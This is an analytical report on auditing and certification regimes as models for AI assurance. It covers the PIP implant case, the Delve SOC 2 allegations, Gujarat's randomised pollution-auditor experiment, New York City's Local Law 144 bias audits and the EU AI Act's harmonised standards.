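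The conference paper also found that share prices rose after companies received Cyber Essentials, a British certificate that requires particular protections such as firewalls and software updates. Some British government contracts require the certificate, so investors might have expected more sales. The rise therefore doesn't show that investors prefer specific technical requirements to a management system.

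Measuring certification's effect on breaches directly would be difficult. A company may seek certification because hackers have just broken in, or because it holds data that attracts them, and either would make certified companies look less secure than they are. A good security team also discovers intrusions that a poor one would miss, so an uncertified company that reports fewer breaches than a certified one may be safer or may have detected fewer of them.

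### The PIP breast implants

Statistical studies mostly describe companies that make some effort to follow the rules, unlike the French breast implant maker Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP). For years PIP sold implants filled with industrial silicone, although the CE mark it had received, which products need for sale in the EU, was for implants with medical silicone. A French court later convicted its founder and several executives and managers of fraud, according to National Law Review's *Liability Spotlight now on the Notified Bodies*.

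EU law allowed manufacturers of high-risk devices to get the mark by having a notified body audit their quality system and examine the product's design. A notified body is an organisation, often a private company, that a government has designated for this work. PIP chose TÜV Rheinland, a large German certifier, which visited it eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. TÜV Rheinland never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017).

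Elisabeth Schmitt received PIP implants in Germany in December 2008. The French authorities discovered in 2010 that PIP was using industrial silicone, and Schmitt had her implants removed in 2012. By then PIP was insolvent, so she sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that a check of PIP's delivery notes and invoices would have shown what silicone it was buying.

TÜV Rheinland said PIP had deceived it too. A German appeal court found TÜV Rheinland not at fault, reasoning that regular announced visits were enough when nothing suggested improper production. The case then went to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, which asked the EU court what the law required of a notified body.

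The EU court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or read business records. They were allowed to do these things, and had to take all necessary steps if evidence suggested that a device might not comply. The court also held that notified bodies' work is meant to protect patients, but that national law determines when patients can claim compensation.

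This is a reasonable reading of the law as it stood, but the law had a weakness. A certifier had to investigate once it had evidence of a problem, but it was unlikely to find any if it announced its visits and did not read invoices. A dishonest manufacturer could use the notice to hide drums of the wrong silicone. Announced audits can still be useful when the manufacturer is honest, because its staff will show the auditor what they actually do and may welcome advice on what they have overlooked.

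Medtech Insight's *EU Court Ruling Throws Confusion On Need For Notified Body Unannounced Inspections* reported that the judgment had left doubt about whether surprise audits were necessary. The EU's Medical Device Regulation, adopted two months later, required notified bodies to carry them out at least once every five years and to test samples of the product. On that schedule, PIP would have had at least two surprise visits in ten years. These might not have exposed its fraud, but PIP would have had to be ready to hide it on any working day.

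### How far this record applies to AI

ISO/IEC 42001 certification involves regular outside audits, so it resembles ISO 14001 more than the early Responsible Care programme. This gives some reason to expect it to achieve something. The American safety study suggests that a standard can improve results without specifying what they should be.

But factory managers know a lot about how to prevent injuries. If they put a guard on a saw, fewer people will cut themselves, and the guard will still work next year. The link between procedure and result is much weaker in AI. The lender in the earlier example could review its data, hold every required meeting and still not know how to stop its model from refusing good couriers. Even a fix that works may stop working after the next retraining, and if the lender rents its model, the supplier may replace it with a version that behaves differently.

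Employers also find out about most serious injuries, and many of these cost them money in lost working time and compensation. They can use a management system to investigate what went wrong each time. The lender gets no such signal when it wrongly refuses a courier. ISO/IEC 42001 is therefore likely to help most with failures that embarrass the company or cost it money, such as a chatbot that insults customers, and probably less with AI systems that harm outsiders without their knowing it. The standard's impact assessment is meant to correct for this, but nobody has tested whether it does.

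The PIP case applies more directly to AI. An AI company could show its auditor a carefully tested model while its customers use a cheaper or newer one. The equivalent of PIP's invoices would be the deployment log, which records the model version in use at any time. An auditor could ask without warning for the log from a random day and check that the company had tested the version in use that day. This would take much less time than a surprise visit to a factory, although a determined fraudster could falsify the log too.

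The best AI companies may not be the ones that get certified. In the United States and Denmark, safer workplaces tended to get certified, but dirtier chemical companies tended to join Responsible Care. A company might seek an AI certificate because it has managed AI well for years, or because its customers have started to worry.

Researchers could eventually find out which is more common if they had better data. The safety and pollution studies were possible because governments made companies report injuries and toxic emissions whether or not they had a certificate. No comparable register records how often companies' AI systems wrongly refuse a loan or reject a qualified applicant. Unless governments create one, researchers studying ISO/IEC 42001 in ten years may have to make do with share prices, as they have with ISO/IEC 27001.

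## Auditor independence: the Delve allegations and an experiment in Gujarat

TÜV Rheinland's defence in the breast implant case was that a dishonest client had fooled it. But an auditor can also fail without being fooled, because the client chooses it, pays it, and can pick one that asks fewer questions next time. In March 2026 an anonymous writer alleged that Delve, an American start-up that sells compliance software, itself produced the conclusions that independent auditors were supposed to reach.

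The allegations concern data security rather than AI, and no court, regulator or professional body seems to have ruled on whether they are true. An experiment with polluting factories in Gujarat, in western India, provides much firmer evidence about auditors' independence.

### What a SOC 2 report is

American companies that store other people's data often have to show their customers a SOC 2 report. This is a report, not a certificate, from a licensed accounting firm that has examined the company's security controls under standards set by the AICPA, the professional body for American accountants. A Type 1 report covers how the controls are designed at one point in time, while a Type 2 report covers whether they worked over a period, according to *SOC 2 Audit Quality Faces New Pressure As Vendor Risk Grows* (2026) by the security consultancy Bright Defense.

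The company describes its own system and lists its controls. The auditor then decides how to test each control, runs the tests, and writes up the results and an overall opinion. If a company claims to back up its data every day, the auditor might ask for the backup logs from ten random days. Companies may use software to collect those logs, and many do, but neither the company nor its software supplier may write the auditor's conclusion.

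### What the leaked drafts contained

Two former MIT students founded Delve in 2023 and promised to make all this much faster. The company reached a valuation of $300 million, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026).

In December 2025, an anonymous email warned hundreds of Delve's clients that a spreadsheet with links to their draft audit reports was open to anyone online. One of those clients later analysed the files under the pseudonym DeepDelver and counted 575 documents: 494 SOC 2 reports and 81 forms for the security standard ISO/IEC 27001 (DeepDelver, *Delve*, 2026).

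An identical sentence about security software on laptops appears in 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports. That isn't very damning, since companies that buy the same software may well describe their security in the same words. The auditors' tests are harder to explain. DeepDelver found the same test procedures and conclusions in all 259 Type 2 reports in the files. For example, all 259 state that nobody could test whether the company deletes departing customers' data, because no customer had left. In all 259, the entry on cyberattack insurance ends with a conclusion about something else, and the sentence about security incidents is missing a word.

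Even if a young software company had a 95% chance of keeping every customer for three months, the chance that 259 such companies all did so would be less than one in 500,000 (0.95^259). These conclusions therefore almost certainly came from a template. Some drafts contained the auditor's opinion while the company's description of itself was still blank.

DeepDelver also describes being a client. DeepDelver's company had never held a proper board meeting, but it adopted the ready-made minutes of one that the software offered. Becoming "compliant" took about four hours, plus two hours per employee. Doing the work properly later took the company more than 200 hours.

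DeepDelver admits that their company knew its security policies were inaccurate and sent them to customers anyway. This lends the account some credibility, because the admission is embarrassing. But a company in that position also has a strong reason to blame its supplier.

### What Delve admits and what it denies

Delve denies faking anything. Its *Response to Misleading Claims* says that licensed auditors independently test the controls and that only they issue final reports. It describes the board minutes and policies as templates that customers are responsible for correcting. It also says that auditors supply the report templates, and that reports naturally overlap when companies adopt the same controls.

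Both sides agree that the spreadsheet is real. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, Karun Kaushik, Delve's chief executive, calls it "our audit tracking spreadsheet" and alleges that an attacker bought Delve's service under false pretences to steal it. According to DeepDelver, Kaushik had told clients in December that human error had made the document public. The theft, if it happened, would be evidence about the accuser's motives, but it would not explain why the drafts contain test results.

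Delve also confirms part of the sequence, saying that customers receive a draft report to edit and that auditors test the controls afterwards. That could be harmless if the draft left the results blank, or if the auditors replaced the standard wording with what they found. In either case, the final reports would differ from the drafts. DeepDelver compared the two versions for a company called Ziina and found that only the auditor's digital signature was new, and says the same is true of the other companies. An investigator could settle this by collecting the final reports and asking the audit firms for their working papers, which would show whether anyone had looked at a backup log.

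Kaushik concedes that Delve grew too quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve has stopped all automation that touches the auditors' work and is removing audit firms that do not meet its standards. It has also offered every active customer a free new audit. These steps suggest that something was wrong with the audits, but Delve has not admitted to fabricating evidence or conclusions.

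### What has happened since

Investors quickly distanced themselves from Delve. Y Combinator, the start-up programme that had backed it, removed the company from its directory, which Delve's other founder, Selin Kocalar, described as "parting ways". Insight Partners apparently took down an article explaining its $32 million investment, according to StrictlyVC's *High Profile Startup Delve Faces Fraud Accusations*. Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* reports that clients including Wispr Flow and 11x announced they were moving to rival platforms.

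DeepDelver says that most of the reports went through the audit firm Accorp, and accuses the firm of signing whatever Delve sent. The blog Development Corporate reports that Accorp has publicly denied any affiliation with Delve. Drafts that carry Accorp's licence number seem to contradict this denial, but a number in a template does not prove that the firm agreed to its use.

One of Delve's customers, the AI start-up Context AI, later disclosed a security incident. TechCrunch's *Another customer of troubled startup Delve suffered a big security incident* confirmed that Delve had handled Context AI's certifications. The incident is weak evidence against Delve, because companies with excellent audits suffer incidents too.

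The AICPA has tightened its supervision without naming Delve. In May 2026 it told the accountants who review other firms' work to look for SOC 2 reports with identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Such reports do not meet professional standards, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026). The AICPA suggests that reviewers who suspect a problem compare several reports from the same firm, often about five.

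That check is easy and effective against the pattern in the leaked drafts, because if every report is the same, a reviewer needs to read only two to notice. But a firm that wanted to cheat could now ask a language model to word each report differently, and the reviewer would then have to look at the evidence behind the reports. Reviews are also required only every three years (AICPA, *Peer Review Summary*, 2025), and the firm under review usually hires its own reviewer.

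### Why this matters for AI certificates

There is no evidence that the alleged practices affected any ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The leaked files contain no such certificates, and DeepDelver says that Delve sent clients who wanted the AI standard to outside consultants, who did the work by hand.

Delve did sell help with ISO/IEC 42001, though. Its page *Get ISO 42001 compliant in days, not months* includes a timetable that adds up to at least two weeks. In its AWS Marketplace listing, Delve also offers help with the NIST AI Risk Management Framework. Delve describes itself as compliant with ISO/IEC 42001 on its public "trust page", but the page does not name a certification body, so readers cannot tell from it whether an accredited certifier ever audited the company.

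Thoropass, a New York company, also supports both SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001, and combines compliance software with its own accounting firm, according to YesPress' *Thoropass*. It assigns an auditor on the first day, whereas traditional auditors often arrived at the end and rejected half the evidence. Customers probably prefer this, but it means that the same business earns money both from making the audit go smoothly and from deciding whether the client passes. Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001 face stricter rules, since ISO/IEC 42006 bars them from advising the companies they certify, but the client still chooses and pays them.

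An audit's price can indicate how much checking is possible. DeepDelver reports that Delve first asked for $15,000 for SOC 2, then offered SOC 2, ISO/IEC 27001 and a penetration test (an attempt by hired experts to break in) together for $6,000. DeepDelver also reports a separate offer from an audit firm's director to do both audits for less than $2,000, but has not published the messages. At $100 an hour, $2,000 would pay for 20 hours of work on the two audits, including writing the reports.

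Buyers could push back against this by reading the reports, but many have no reason to. In DeepDelver's experience, quite a few large customers ticked a box without ever opening the report. *The Delve Scandal* (2026), by the law firm Jackson Lewis, warns buyers against this habit. Customers who asked questions found the problem quickly. A request for penetration test results would have been enough, because DeepDelver's company had never had a penetration test. The company lost several deals this way.

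A customer who ticks the box gets the document it needs for its files. The seller wants the deal, and the auditor wants to be hired again. The people whose data the seller holds would want a stricter audit, as would applicants scored by an AI system, but neither group is involved in the purchase. Coalfire's *Fraudulent GRC Allegations* calls the Delve case extreme but says that putting speed and profit before audit quality is not unusual. Coalfire, which assessed Workday's AI governance, sells more thorough audits and so benefits from this argument, but the incentives it describes are real.

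### Polluters who stopped choosing their auditors

Gujarat had the same arrangement for pollution audits. The state required certain factories to hire a private auditor every year to measure what came out of their chimneys and drains and report the readings to the regulator. The factory chose the auditor and negotiated the fee. An auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect to lose the client.

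The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested an alternative with the regulator over two years, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They took 473 factories and randomly assigned about half to a new system, which differed from the old one in several ways:

- The factory no longer chose its auditor, who came from a random draw.
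- A central pool paid the auditor instead of the factory.
- The fee was the same for every audit, so nobody could bargain over it.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements, which the study calls back-checks.

In the second year, auditors in the new system also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers also had independent measurements from factories that stayed in the old system. Auditors reported that 7% of these factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but the independent measurements showed that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered just below the limit, which suggests that many auditors chose readings that would show the factory complied.

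Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked in both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully about the factories in the new one, so the improvement was not due to the new system attracting more honest people.

The factories' emissions then fell by 0.21 standard deviations relative to the other group's (a standard deviation measures how much readings typically vary between factories). The average fall was modest, but it came mostly from the worst polluters, who had most to fear from the regulator once it knew their true emissions. This is better evidence than any available for management-system certificates, because random assignment rules out a selection effect.

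The experiment cannot show which part of the new system made auditors honest, because the factories got all of it or none of it. If auditors became honest because factories could no longer dismiss them, random assignment might be enough. If they were afraid of the back-checks, a regulator could let companies keep choosing their auditors and repeat some of the audits. To find out, the researchers would have needed further groups of factories, each with only one of the changes. The accuracy bonus came later than the rest, but by then auditors also had a year's experience of the system, so comparing the two years cannot isolate the bonus's effect either.

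Back-checks would also often be harder to apply to AI audits. Gujarat had a legal limit for particulates, and a second engineer could measure the same chimney. For AI there is often no agreed limit, and two competent, honest auditors could choose different tests and reach different results. Back-checks would work best where the auditor has to follow a fixed procedure, such as calculating how often a model rejects applicants from each group.

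### What could make AI auditors more independent

The simplest proposal is a register of approved auditors, from which a regulator or professional body could remove those who do poor work. In *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini surveyed 152 people involved in auditing algorithms, and recommended formal evaluation and possibly accreditation of auditors. A register would help buyers avoid unqualified auditors, but the threat of removal deters poor work only if somebody is likely to discover it. Gujarat's auditors already needed the regulator's approval, and most of the false readings came from people who had it.

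Back-checks would make that more likely. If a regulator repeats one in five audits, chosen at random, and an auditor signs ten false reports a year, there is an 89% chance that the regulator will recheck at least one of them. The repeat audits would add roughly a fifth to the total cost, which seems cheap for such a strong deterrent.

A central pool would be harder to set up. Companies would pay a fee into it, perhaps based on their size and the risk of their systems, and a regulator or industry body would assign and pay the auditors. This would work only if audits were compulsory, since a company that wanted a voluntary certificate could buy one outside the pool. Even compulsory schemes do not usually assign and pay auditors this way. New York City, for example, requires an independent audit of automated hiring tools but lets the company choose and pay the auditor.

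Random assignment also works only if any auditor on the list can do the job. Measuring dust is much the same in a dye works and a paper mill, but an expert on credit models may know nothing about software that analyses X-rays. The regulator could draw at random among specialists, but if a specialism has only four firms and two have advised the company, only two are left to draw from.

Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini also want companies to disclose the main findings of their audits. The Delve case is a good argument for this, because each customer saw only one report, which looked professional, and nobody could notice that hundreds were alike until someone compared them. Publishing the reports in full could help hackers, since some of the leaked drafts contained diagrams of the clients' systems. But an audit firm could publish its tests and results without the diagrams, or file the complete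 reports with a regulator that compares them.

Another option is to make auditors pay when their negligence harms someone. IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) warns that companies that relied on flawed certifications may bear the liability themselves. If a wrongly rejected borrower could sue the auditor of a credit model, the auditor would have a reason to rerun the tests, but also to charge more, refuse difficult clients, or word its opinion so narrowly that it covered almost nothing. The borrower would still have to prove that a better audit would have changed the decision.

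In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), the UK government planned first to bring together a group of organisations to write a voluntary code of ethics for auditors, a framework of the skills they need, and guidance on the information companies should give them. It saw certifying or registering individual professionals as a possible later step. It was more cautious about accrediting whole firms, because there were too few settled standards to judge them against. It also set aside £11 million for research into new methods of assurance.

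This caution is reasonable. If the government had demanded accredited auditors in 2025, there would have been few people to accredit and little agreement on what they should check. Large AI companies could have outbid smaller ones for the good auditors, leaving small companies to wait or pay more than they could afford. Strict rules can also make poor audits more common, because companies that face a legal deadline and can't find an auditor may turn to anyone who offers a report in a few days.

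But a voluntary code does little to change who pays the auditor. A skilled auditor who signs the code still has a reason to please clients who might hire them again. The government could have used part of the £11 million to repeat the Gujarat experiment with AI. It could have paid for randomly assigned auditors to audit the systems of a few dozen companies that volunteered, and for a second team to repeat some of the audits. Companies that volunteer are probably better than average, but the results would at least have shown how often two auditors of the same system agree.

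## New York City's compulsory bias audits of hiring tools

In 2021, New York City passed Local Law 144, which forbids employers to screen candidates for a job or promotion with certain automated tools unless an independent auditor has checked the tool for bias within the past year. Employers choose and pay the auditor. They must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates about the tool. Enforcement began in July 2023. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), the city was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

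Unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor, an auditor under Local Law 144 has to calculate how often a tool selects people from different groups.

### Which tools the law covers

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) defines which tools the law covers. A tool is covered if it uses machine learning or a similar technique to produce a score, ranking, recommendation or other simple output, and if the employer, when making the decision, relies on that output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in another way.

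This test can have the odd result of covering one tool and exempting another that has more influence. The law covers a tool if its score gets 34% of the weight and a manager's rating and the candidate's experience get 33% each. If the score and the manager's rating get 50% each, the law doesn't apply, because the score doesn't outweigh the rating. Employers decide for themselves whether a tool meets the test, and a recruiter who glances at a score while reading a CV may not know how much it affected the decision.

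The law covers early screening as well as final decisions, according to the department's FAQ, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). It does not cover software that searches a database for people to invite to apply, because those people have not yet applied.

Employers must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using a tool, and a general statement on the careers page is enough. The notice must name the qualifications or characteristics that the tool assesses and explain how to ask for a different selection process, though employers do not have to offer one.

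Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). At that rate, a violation lasting a year would cost about $550,000.

### Calculating the impact ratio

The audit's main figure is the impact ratio, a group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group. Suppose 200 women and 200 men apply for a job, and the tool selects 40 women and 60 men. The selection rates are 0.20 and 0.30, so the impact ratio for women is 0.20/0.30, or 0.67. The ratio for men, as the most selected group, is 1.

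The auditor has to calculate this separately for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations such as Asian women. Combinations can reveal problems that don't show up in the broader categories, but some of the groups are tiny. In one of the department's worked examples, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native women, for a ratio of 0.79. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. An auditor may leave out the ratio for a group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why.

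If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can miss a large gap among the highest scorers. For example, if 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But if the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 16 of them are men, a man's chance of an interview is four times a woman's.

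American regulators use the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 suggests a selection method disadvantages a group. They also consider whether the gap could be due to chance. If the tool in the first example treated both sexes alike, a gap as large as 40 against 60 would occur only about 2% of the time. If 4 of 20 women and 6 of 20 men were selected, the ratio would still be 0.67, but chance could easily explain the gap.

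Local Law 144 does not adopt the four-fifths rule or any other pass mark. In another of the department's examples, an employer scores applicants for "culture fit", and the audit finds ratios of 0.58 for white applicants, 0.65 for Asian applicants and 0.33 for Asian women. The employer could publish these figures and keep using the tool without violating Local Law 144. The department confirms in its answers that the law requires no specific action after a bad result, but adds that other laws still prohibit discrimination.

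### What employers have published

For *Null Compliance*, 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and recorded what a job applicant would find. Only 18 had posted an audit report, and 13 a notice to candidates.

These numbers are very low, but they don't prove that any particular employer broke the law. An employer that posts nothing might not use an automated tool. It may have decided that its recruiters' judgement outweighs the tool's score, in which case the law doesn't apply. Or it may be ignoring the law. An outsider can't tell which, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance".

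The published audits probably also make hiring tools look less biased than they typically are, because an employer that dislikes its audit result can give the tool's score a little less weight, conclude that the law no longer covers the tool, and publish nothing. The city could make this harder by requiring every large employer to post either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool, so that an employer that posted neither would clearly be in breach.

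For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find by early November 2024, 16 months after enforcement began. They found 44 reports covering 116 audits.

Job seekers seem to get little use from the audits and the notices about them. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes a project with Cornell University and the Data & Society Research Institute, concludes that job seekers can't be expected to find or use either. Those who do find an audit learn only how a tool treated large groups in the past, and they may have no other way to apply for the job.

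### The auditors' difficulties

The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. But the department keeps no list of approved auditors and requires no qualifications. The vendor may arrange the audit and coordinate data collection.

Groves and colleagues interviewed auditors about the law in 2024 and found that auditors had trouble getting data and that people disagreed about who counts as a legitimate auditor. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) cites both as common obstacles to auditing algorithms. The disagreement is unsurprising, since a statistician, a law firm and a software company could all claim to meet the department's definition. Poor access to data is more serious, because an auditor given a vendor's spreadsheet of results can calculate correctly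 without knowing whether any results are missing.

The rules also leave a lot to the auditor's judgement. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that they do not specify how the auditor gets access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. An auditor may leave out certain time periods if the published summary discloses this. Two honest auditors could therefore report different ratios for the same tool.

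The required calculations are simple enough to automate. Eticas, an auditing company, built software to do this and described the experience in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (Galdon Clavell and González Sendino, 2025). Eticas has an interest in selling broader audits, but the problems it identifies with the law are plausible. They include the reliability of the data and the choice of demographic groups, which automating the calculations does not fix.

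### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, concluded in a review published in December 2025 that the department's enforcement between July 2023 and June 2025 was "ineffective".

The department relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tried to file some by calling 311, the city's public information line. DLA Piper reports that 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that one caller was told to complain to the employer that had allegedly broken the law.

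The department had also reviewed 32 companies that had published audits, and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems with matters such as the quality of the audit, the auditor's independence and the public posting. Nobody has fully investigated these potential problems, and several could belong to one company. Both reviews covered only companies that had published audits, so neither count includes employers that ignored the law altogether.

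The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and didn't have the resources to do much beyond responding to complaints. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and part of another. Among other things, it promised to track complaints properly, check whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of tools. But it declined to find out why it received so few complaints, to create a process for finding unreported violations, or to fully investigate the potential problems the Comptroller had identified.

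The department's point about non-compliance is weak because most of the test complaints never reached the department, and candidates who receive no notice have no reason to suspect there is anything to complain about.

Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits, and DLA Piper sells legal advice about them. Both firms benefit if employers expect stricter enforcement, but their accounts of the Comptroller's findings agree.

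### What changed in 2026

The department's commissioner is now Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission and has a reputation for aggressive enforcement. The department also has more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division, according to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) by the law firm WilmerHale. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that Levine gave a speech in the autumn about enforcing existing laws against AI companies. WilmerHale advises companies to list their automated hiring tools before the department contacts them.

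Extra staff could make a big difference, but only if the department uses them to look for employers that have posted nothing. The department refused to do this in its reply to the Comptroller.

The law's requirements seem unchanged since 2023. The city council has ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, in *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026). By contrast, Illinois has since January 2026 required employers to give notice when they use AI in employment decisions and explicitly prohibited using it to discriminate, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

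### What a completed audit leaves out

Gerchick and colleagues note that some people, including auditors who have carried out these audits, argue that the audits do not fully evaluate a hiring tool. One reason is that an employer can rely on an audit that pools data from many employers, even if the jobs are not similar, as long as the employer has contributed its own data or is using the tool for the first time.

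Sarah Bana, an economist at Chapman University, warned that a model might favour a group for warehouse jobs and disfavour it for finance jobs, and the average would look balanced (Dunham, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, 2026). The hypothetical numbers below illustrate this.

| Job | Black applicants selected | White applicants selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
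| Warehouse | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.67 (white applicants) |
| Finance | 20 of 100 | 40 of 100 | 0.50 (Black applicants) |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in real data from pymetrics, a vendor that has applicants play online games and recommends some of them to employers based on how they play. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Overall, the tool recommended 58.3% of white applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. The ratios for all other groups were also above 0.8.

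When positions were analysed separately, 10.6% of the 772 with enough data on Black applicants had a ratio below 0.8 for them and a gap too large to attribute to chance. These positions received about 26% of all applications from Black applicants. The gaps appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove bias from each of its models.

The data run from 2018 to 2022, before enforcement began, and include many applicants outside the United States, so the study did not examine audits under Local Law 144. But a vendor with the same results today could publish the 0.90 figure and satisfy the law.

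Pooling results by group also can't show whether a tool keeps rejecting the same individuals. Among people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics, 4% were not recommended for any of the ten, which is more than chance would explain.

Missing data is another weakness. Almost 60% of the applicants in the pymetrics data had not stated their race. Under the city's rules, the auditor must report how many people are missing from the calculation, but may not guess their race or sex. This avoids wrong guesses, but the ratio could be quite different among the people left out. If the auditor thinks there is too little data for a statistically significant audit, the employer can use test data instead. The department has not defined "statistically significant", and its only requirement for test data is that the summary explain where the data came from. An audit could therefore use invented applicants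 who are not much like the real ones.

The audit also doesn't examine whether the tool predicts who will do the job well. A tool that picked applicants at random would have impact ratios close to 1 in a large sample, but it would be useless to the employer and unfair to the best candidates. A low ratio doesn't always make a tool unlawful, because American employers can defend a selection method by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. A court would need evidence that the audit doesn't provide to judge that defence. For example, pymetrics trained each model to recognise people who play its games like the employer's current staff, but impact ratios don't measure whether such people make better employees.

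The law requires audits to cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability, so even a flawless audit would not address the age claims against Workday.

### What the law achieves

Despite these gaps, Local Law 144 gives outsiders figures on how a hiring tool affects different groups of applicants, which a management-system certificate does not. Employers must publish the number of applicants and the selection rate for each group, so anyone can check the ratios between those rates. If the ratio for women is 0.67, a journalist or a rejected candidate's lawyer can ask the employer to explain it.

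Publishing the audits also lets researchers study them. *Auditing the Audits* was possible because employers had to post their results, whereas certifiers usually share the findings of ISO/IEC 42001 audits only with their clients. The Comptroller's criticism of the department also relied partly on rereading published audits.

Some of the gaps would be fairly easy to fill. Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors calculate ratios for each position, and a vendor could supply the data from records it already holds. But smaller groups give less reliable ratios, and more than half of the pymetrics positions had too few Black applicants who stated their race to analyse. An auditor could report separate ratios for positions with enough applicants and pool only similar jobs for the rest. Adding age would be harder, because many employers don't ask applicants their age, and some applicants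 would reasonably worry about why they were asked.

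## The EU AI Act: standards that carry a legal presumption

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, sets requirements for the AI system itself, whereas an employer in New York can publish a very poor impact ratio and keep using its hiring tool. The Act's most detailed requirements apply to "high-risk" systems. These include software that screens job applicants, assesses people's creditworthiness or ranks emergency calls, and AI that performs a safety function in products such as lifts.

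A company that develops such a system and sells it, or uses it under its own name, is the system's provider. Providers have to manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs, explain the system to its users and make human oversight possible. They must also achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. That word is too vague for an engineer to test a model against, so the EU is relying on technical standards to turn such phrases into requirements people can check.

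### How a standard gets its legal force

Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the details to standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, described how this works for AI in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission first asks recognised standards bodies to write a standard. For AI, these are CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, drafts the standard and takes public comments. The Commission then checks whether the final text reflects the Act and, if it does, cites the standard in the Official Journal, where the EU publishes its laws.

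A standard written at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard. Once the Commission has cited it, anyone who follows it has a "presumption of conformity" with the legal requirements it covers. Providers can show in another way that they comply, but then they have to persuade the authorities themselves. If they have the presumption, the authorities have to disprove conformity, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

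The burden of proof could decide a case like that of the lender whose credit model wrongly refused couriers. Suppose a cited standard required lenders to test their models on every group that makes up at least 5% of applicants, and couriers made up 3%. The lender could follow the standard without testing its model on couriers. An authority could still rebut the presumption by showing that the model refuses 30% of couriers who would have repaid, but the lender may have no data showing whether refused couriers would have repaid.

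The Act also covers systems that meet every requirement but still threaten people's safety or rights. A national authority that finds such a system must make the provider deal with the risk. The EU's lawmakers evidently did not regard compliance as proof that a system is harmless.

### Most providers assess themselves

For hiring, lending, education and most other listed uses, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. It confirms that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its technical documentation, and verifies that its design process and monitoring after launch match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and applies the CE mark. A CE mark on a credit model would therefore usually be a first-party claim, although many people probably take it for official approval.

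The rules are stricter for biometric systems, such as those that identify faces in a crowd or infer emotions. Their providers can choose to assess themselves only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or substitutes written by the Commission. Otherwise, they need a notified body, a designated outside assessor like the one that failed to catch the breast implant maker PIP.

That exception gives standards a second legal effect, because following them can remove the need for an outside check. Providers can make little use of it yet, because the Commission appears to have cited only one AI standard, which covers quality management. Without standards or substitutes for the other requirements, a provider of facial recognition would have to use a notified body.

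Under the AI Act, notified bodies can examine more evidence than TÜV Rheinland was required to examine in the PIP case. They examine the provider's quality management system and the documentation of the AI system. They can access training and test data, and if the provider's tests don't satisfy them, they must run their own. In most cases, however, the provider chooses and pays the notified body.

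AI in a product that has its own EU safety rules generally goes through that product's existing approval procedure, with the AI requirements added. Whether an outsider checks the AI therefore depends on the product.

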